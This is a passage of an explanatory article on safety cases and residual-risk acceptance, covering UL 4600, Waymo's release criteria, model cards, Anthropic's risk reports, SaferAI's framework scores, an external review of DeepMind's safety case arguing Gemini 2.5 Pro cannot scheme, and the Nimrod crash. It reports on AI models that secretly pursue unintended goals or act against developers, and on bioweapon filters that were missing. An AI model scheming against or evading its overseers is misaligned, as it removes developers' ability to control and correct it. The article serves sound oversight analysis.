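| Argument | The office park was like the town except for who walked there. The company therefore estimates the risk to blind pedestrians separately and adds it to the rest |
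| Defeater, answered | "No blind people took part in the first test." The volunteers' walks provide the missing evidence |
| Defeaters, unanswered | The volunteers knew a robot was there. Traffic may drown out the beep. The 300,000 km were on the old software |
| Residual risk | For a blind resident who passes a robot weekly, about one injury in 20 years, possibly one in six |
| Accepted by | The chief operating officer, for three months and one district, after meeting a local association of blind people. Another injury of this kind ends the acceptance |

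The last three rows could go straight into the record of residual risk that NIST asks for under MANAGE 1.4. With that record, the association would know what it could object to, and it might well object to the last row.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, published in March 2023, added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard is mainly about how to build and evaluate a safety case (catalog entry for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023). It contains long lists of prompts so that people writing a safety case at least consider problems they might otherwise forget.

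UL 4600 doesn't set a level of safety, and *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) notes that it has no pass/fail criteria for safety. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarizes the standard's definitions. A vehicle is "safe" if its risk after mitigation is acceptable as defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" also refers back to the safety case. The company that writes the case therefore decides what "safe" means. The NIST framework also leaves this open, but UL 4600 requires the company to put its answer in writing and defend it.

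The standard is more demanding about evidence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined a draft of the standard, gives the example of a company that claims its car perceives its surroundings well enough. The company must report at least how often the car misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. The standard also strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle, whereas carmakers have tended to check hazards one at a time.

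Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, and Widen also want the definition of safety to include enforcing operating limits. A human pilot is supposed to stay out of extreme weather, but a robotaxi has no pilot, so the vehicle itself must not start a trip into dense fog and must respond acceptably if fog develops during the trip. On this view, a claim that a car is safe under defined conditions is incomplete without evidence that the car stays within them.

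### How Waymo approves a release

The industry has no agreed way to build the case that a driverless car is ready, according to Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's own method, in which the company reviews twelve criteria before it approves a release. The method builds on Waymo's earlier account of its safety case, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023).

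Several criteria concern the car's performance. Waymo compares the car's predicted crash rate with an adjusted human rate. It also compares the car with a model of a sober, always attentive driver on how well each avoids collisions. It checks how the car behaves near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often it blocks traffic by stopping. Other criteria concern the company's work, such as whether staff have finished the hazard analyses and dealt with known bugs.

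If a risk is still above "very low" after safeguards, it becomes an "escalated issue". Someone must review and approve each one, and staff must resolve it by a deadline. A Safety Board approves the targets before each evaluation and later approves the release. It can also limit where the new software drives, how quickly it spreads through the fleet and how many miles it covers. Suppose the tests can't rule out a rate of two injury crashes per million miles. If the board allows only 500,000 miles at first, it limits the expected number to one while the company learns more.

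Waymo doesn't add its risks into a single figure, because Favarò and colleagues consider a fully quantitative total unachievable at present. This seems to conflict with the summing that UL 4600 recommends. Waymo's position is reasonable for risks as different as a hacked car and a blocked ambulance, but it means that the company makes the final judgment internally and qualitatively.

The 2025 paper leaves out the numerical targets, although Waymo has published some elsewhere. One of the twelve criteria covers traffic rules and allows for success rates per encounter, such as per stopped school bus. Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses illegally in the months after the paper appeared. Without the target, outsiders can't tell whether it was too loose or the tests missed the problem.

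### Labels, cards and risk reports

Readers without a safety case usually have a label, a card or a report. They can check whether the document states the conditions of use, the tolerance, the residual risk and who accepted that risk.

Rules for medical devices are the strictest on residual risk. In the EU, a device's instructions must state its purpose, intended patients and residual risks. In the US, the public summary for most AI devices gives the indications for use, a comparison with an older device and test results, but need not state residual risk. Neither document has to include the manufacturer's criteria for acceptable risk.

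Model cards are less formal. Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed them in a 2019 paper as short sheets that give a model's intended uses, its test results for different groups of people and any caveats. A system card is longer and covers the model together with its safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, is for vetted users. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed for a new one. That judgment describes the hazard, while the residual risk depends on how well the safeguards work. Anthropic reported finding no critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards.

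In 2026 Anthropic also began publishing risk reports, which come closest to safety cases. The July 8 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one every three to six months. For each threat, the company must describe the evidence and safeguards, assess "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

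| Document | Conditions | Tolerance | Residual risk | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU device instructions | Yes | Not required | Yes | The manufacturer is responsible, but no person need be named |
| US summary for most AI devices | Yes | Not required | Not required, though it covers adverse effects in any clinical tests | Not required |
| Model card | Intended uses | No standard entry | Sometimes, under caveats | No standard entry |
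| Anthropic's September 2026 system card | Two levels of access | Capability thresholds in words | Ratings such as "low" | Under company policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The models in use on a given date | No numerical limit in the policy | Required for each threat | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organized much like a safety case. Its chapter on models that act against their developers' intentions has eight numbered claims and a list of limitations, which are the equivalent of defeaters in a safety case. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely". Another is that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

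"Very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" can each mean a wide range of probabilities. If there is a 1% chance that the problem exists and an 80% chance that the safeguards would catch it, the chance that it exists and gets past them is 0.2%. If the two figures are 10% and 55%, the chance is 4.5%, more than 20 times as high. A reader can't check either result against the company's risk tolerance unless the company states it.

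Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The argument has some force, but any developer can use it, and the limit on acceptable risk then depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring that the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, also approve the report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

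### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

System cards and risk reports describe particular models. Twelve AI companies have also published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, since revised), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI counted what was missing from these frameworks.

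The study scored each of the twelve companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria and gave equal weight to four areas. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a company would get if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
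| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. The peer ceiling is the more useful comparison because it doesn't depend on standards borrowed from nuclear power or aviation. It is based only on provisions that at least one company had already committed to.

None of the twelve expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept, so the definition fits a 1 in 10 chance as well as a 1 in 100,000 chance.

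The companies' thresholds are mostly levels of capability that trigger safeguards. A framework might call for stronger security once a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, without defining how much uplift is meaningful. Stelling and colleagues found that no company showed that its pairs of thresholds and safeguards would keep residual risk below a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest on this criterion, at 50%, because it gave reasons for matching specific security levels to specific capabilities. NIST's requirement that residual risk not exceed the tolerance cannot be checked from documents like these.

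It was often unclear who would accept the risk. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

The scores measure written commitments, which can be better or worse than a company's practice. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share evaluation results. The final framework also left out specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft, and Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The scoring also involved judgment. Campos, one of the researchers, led the writing of the risk management framework behind the criteria, and SaferAI had helped write one of the documents it scored, from the Emirati company G42. The researchers published their reasons for every score, so companies can dispute individual scores. The assessment covers an older version of Anthropic's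 policy, from before the risk reports.

Developers may find vague wording more attractive now that their frameworks have legal force. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. A promise to keep the jailbreak rate below 1% is much easier to violate than a statement that the company "may consider" further safeguards.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

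Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues examined this argument as external reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

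The reviewers first read the safety case separately, to avoid influencing one another, and noted their concerns. They then checked its scope, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, searched every step of the argument for defeaters, and built three opposing cases. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach Nancy Leveson recommends to counter the authors' bias. This approach can introduce its own bias, so such a review is best read as the strongest criticism of the case rather than a neutral verdict.

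The reviewers found parts of the claim unclear. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also asked how long the case would stay valid, since it relies on AI lacking certain abilities and developers are working to improve some of them.

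The reviewers looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike losses exceed the reviewers' own threshold, but that case is enough to weaken the premise.

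Most usefully, the reviewers argue that a doubt can stay in a safety case only if somebody has assessed the risk, communicated it and accepted it. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself, called them important, and said the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company had accepted the remaining risks, but it had neither estimated them nor explained why they were acceptable. In the delivery robot's case, "traffic may drown out the beep" would fail this test if the safety case merely listed it. It would need an estimate of the risk, for example from repeating the walks beside a busy road.

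DeepMind may have a reasonable reply to some of these criticisms. The reviewers applied the standard for a real deployment decision, but admit they couldn't establish whether the company had used the safety case for one or only as research. They also had little contact with the company. They praised it for publishing the argument and the tests, which outsiders could not otherwise have examined.

### Nimrod and confirmation bias

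People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, which the manufacturer (BAE Systems) and the Ministry of Defence completed in 2005. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, concluded in his government investigation, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, and the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Those years of flying were evidence about the average flight, but only weak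 evidence that a rare combination of leaking fuel and heat couldn't occur.

Feakins and colleagues call this sort of exercise "paper safety" and think that AI developers risk repeating it. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, with tests as one part of the evidence. Developers of the most capable AI models tend to start a safety case when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe because tests found no dangerous behavior. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has gone further, suggesting that developers concentrate on gathering evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk from the start.

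One remedy is independent review, but reviewers have to check the evidence properly. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, supported it without properly checking BAE Systems' reports. Waymo has a separate team write its safety case and an additional reviewer check it for bias, but all of them answer to Waymo.

Anthropic, which has invited outside criticism, argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. This conclusion doesn't imply that the risk is high, but a safety case is meant to provide that support. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers,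 according to the change log in Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026).

The value of a review also depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. Under Anthropic's policy, a full external review has better terms, since the reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential. But the policy requires one only if the trust asks for it, or if a model is capable enough to automate AI research and the public report omits important information.

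Another remedy is to keep the case open to correction after release. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the assumptions in a safety case still hold. The delivery company could count how often canes touch its robots and reopen the case if this happens more than once in 100 meetings. Ratiu and colleagues add a second set of indicators to check that the first set is reliable. If the robots' cameras miss half of the contacts, for instance, the count will be falsely reassuring. For AI, even a good indicator may lag behind changes to the system because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a company that builds on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

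Updating also requires developers to report their own failures. Anthropic's policy obliges it to disclose cases in which its safeguards departed from its previous report, and the August report contained a serious one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been missing from 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Any earlier estimate of residual risk that relied on those filters was therefore wrong for those conversations, although their absence doesn't show that anyone misused the model.

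In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It released Fable 5.1 the following month with the higher rating. The company may have had good reasons for the release, but without a stated limit, readers can't tell how high the rating would have to be for it to withhold a model.
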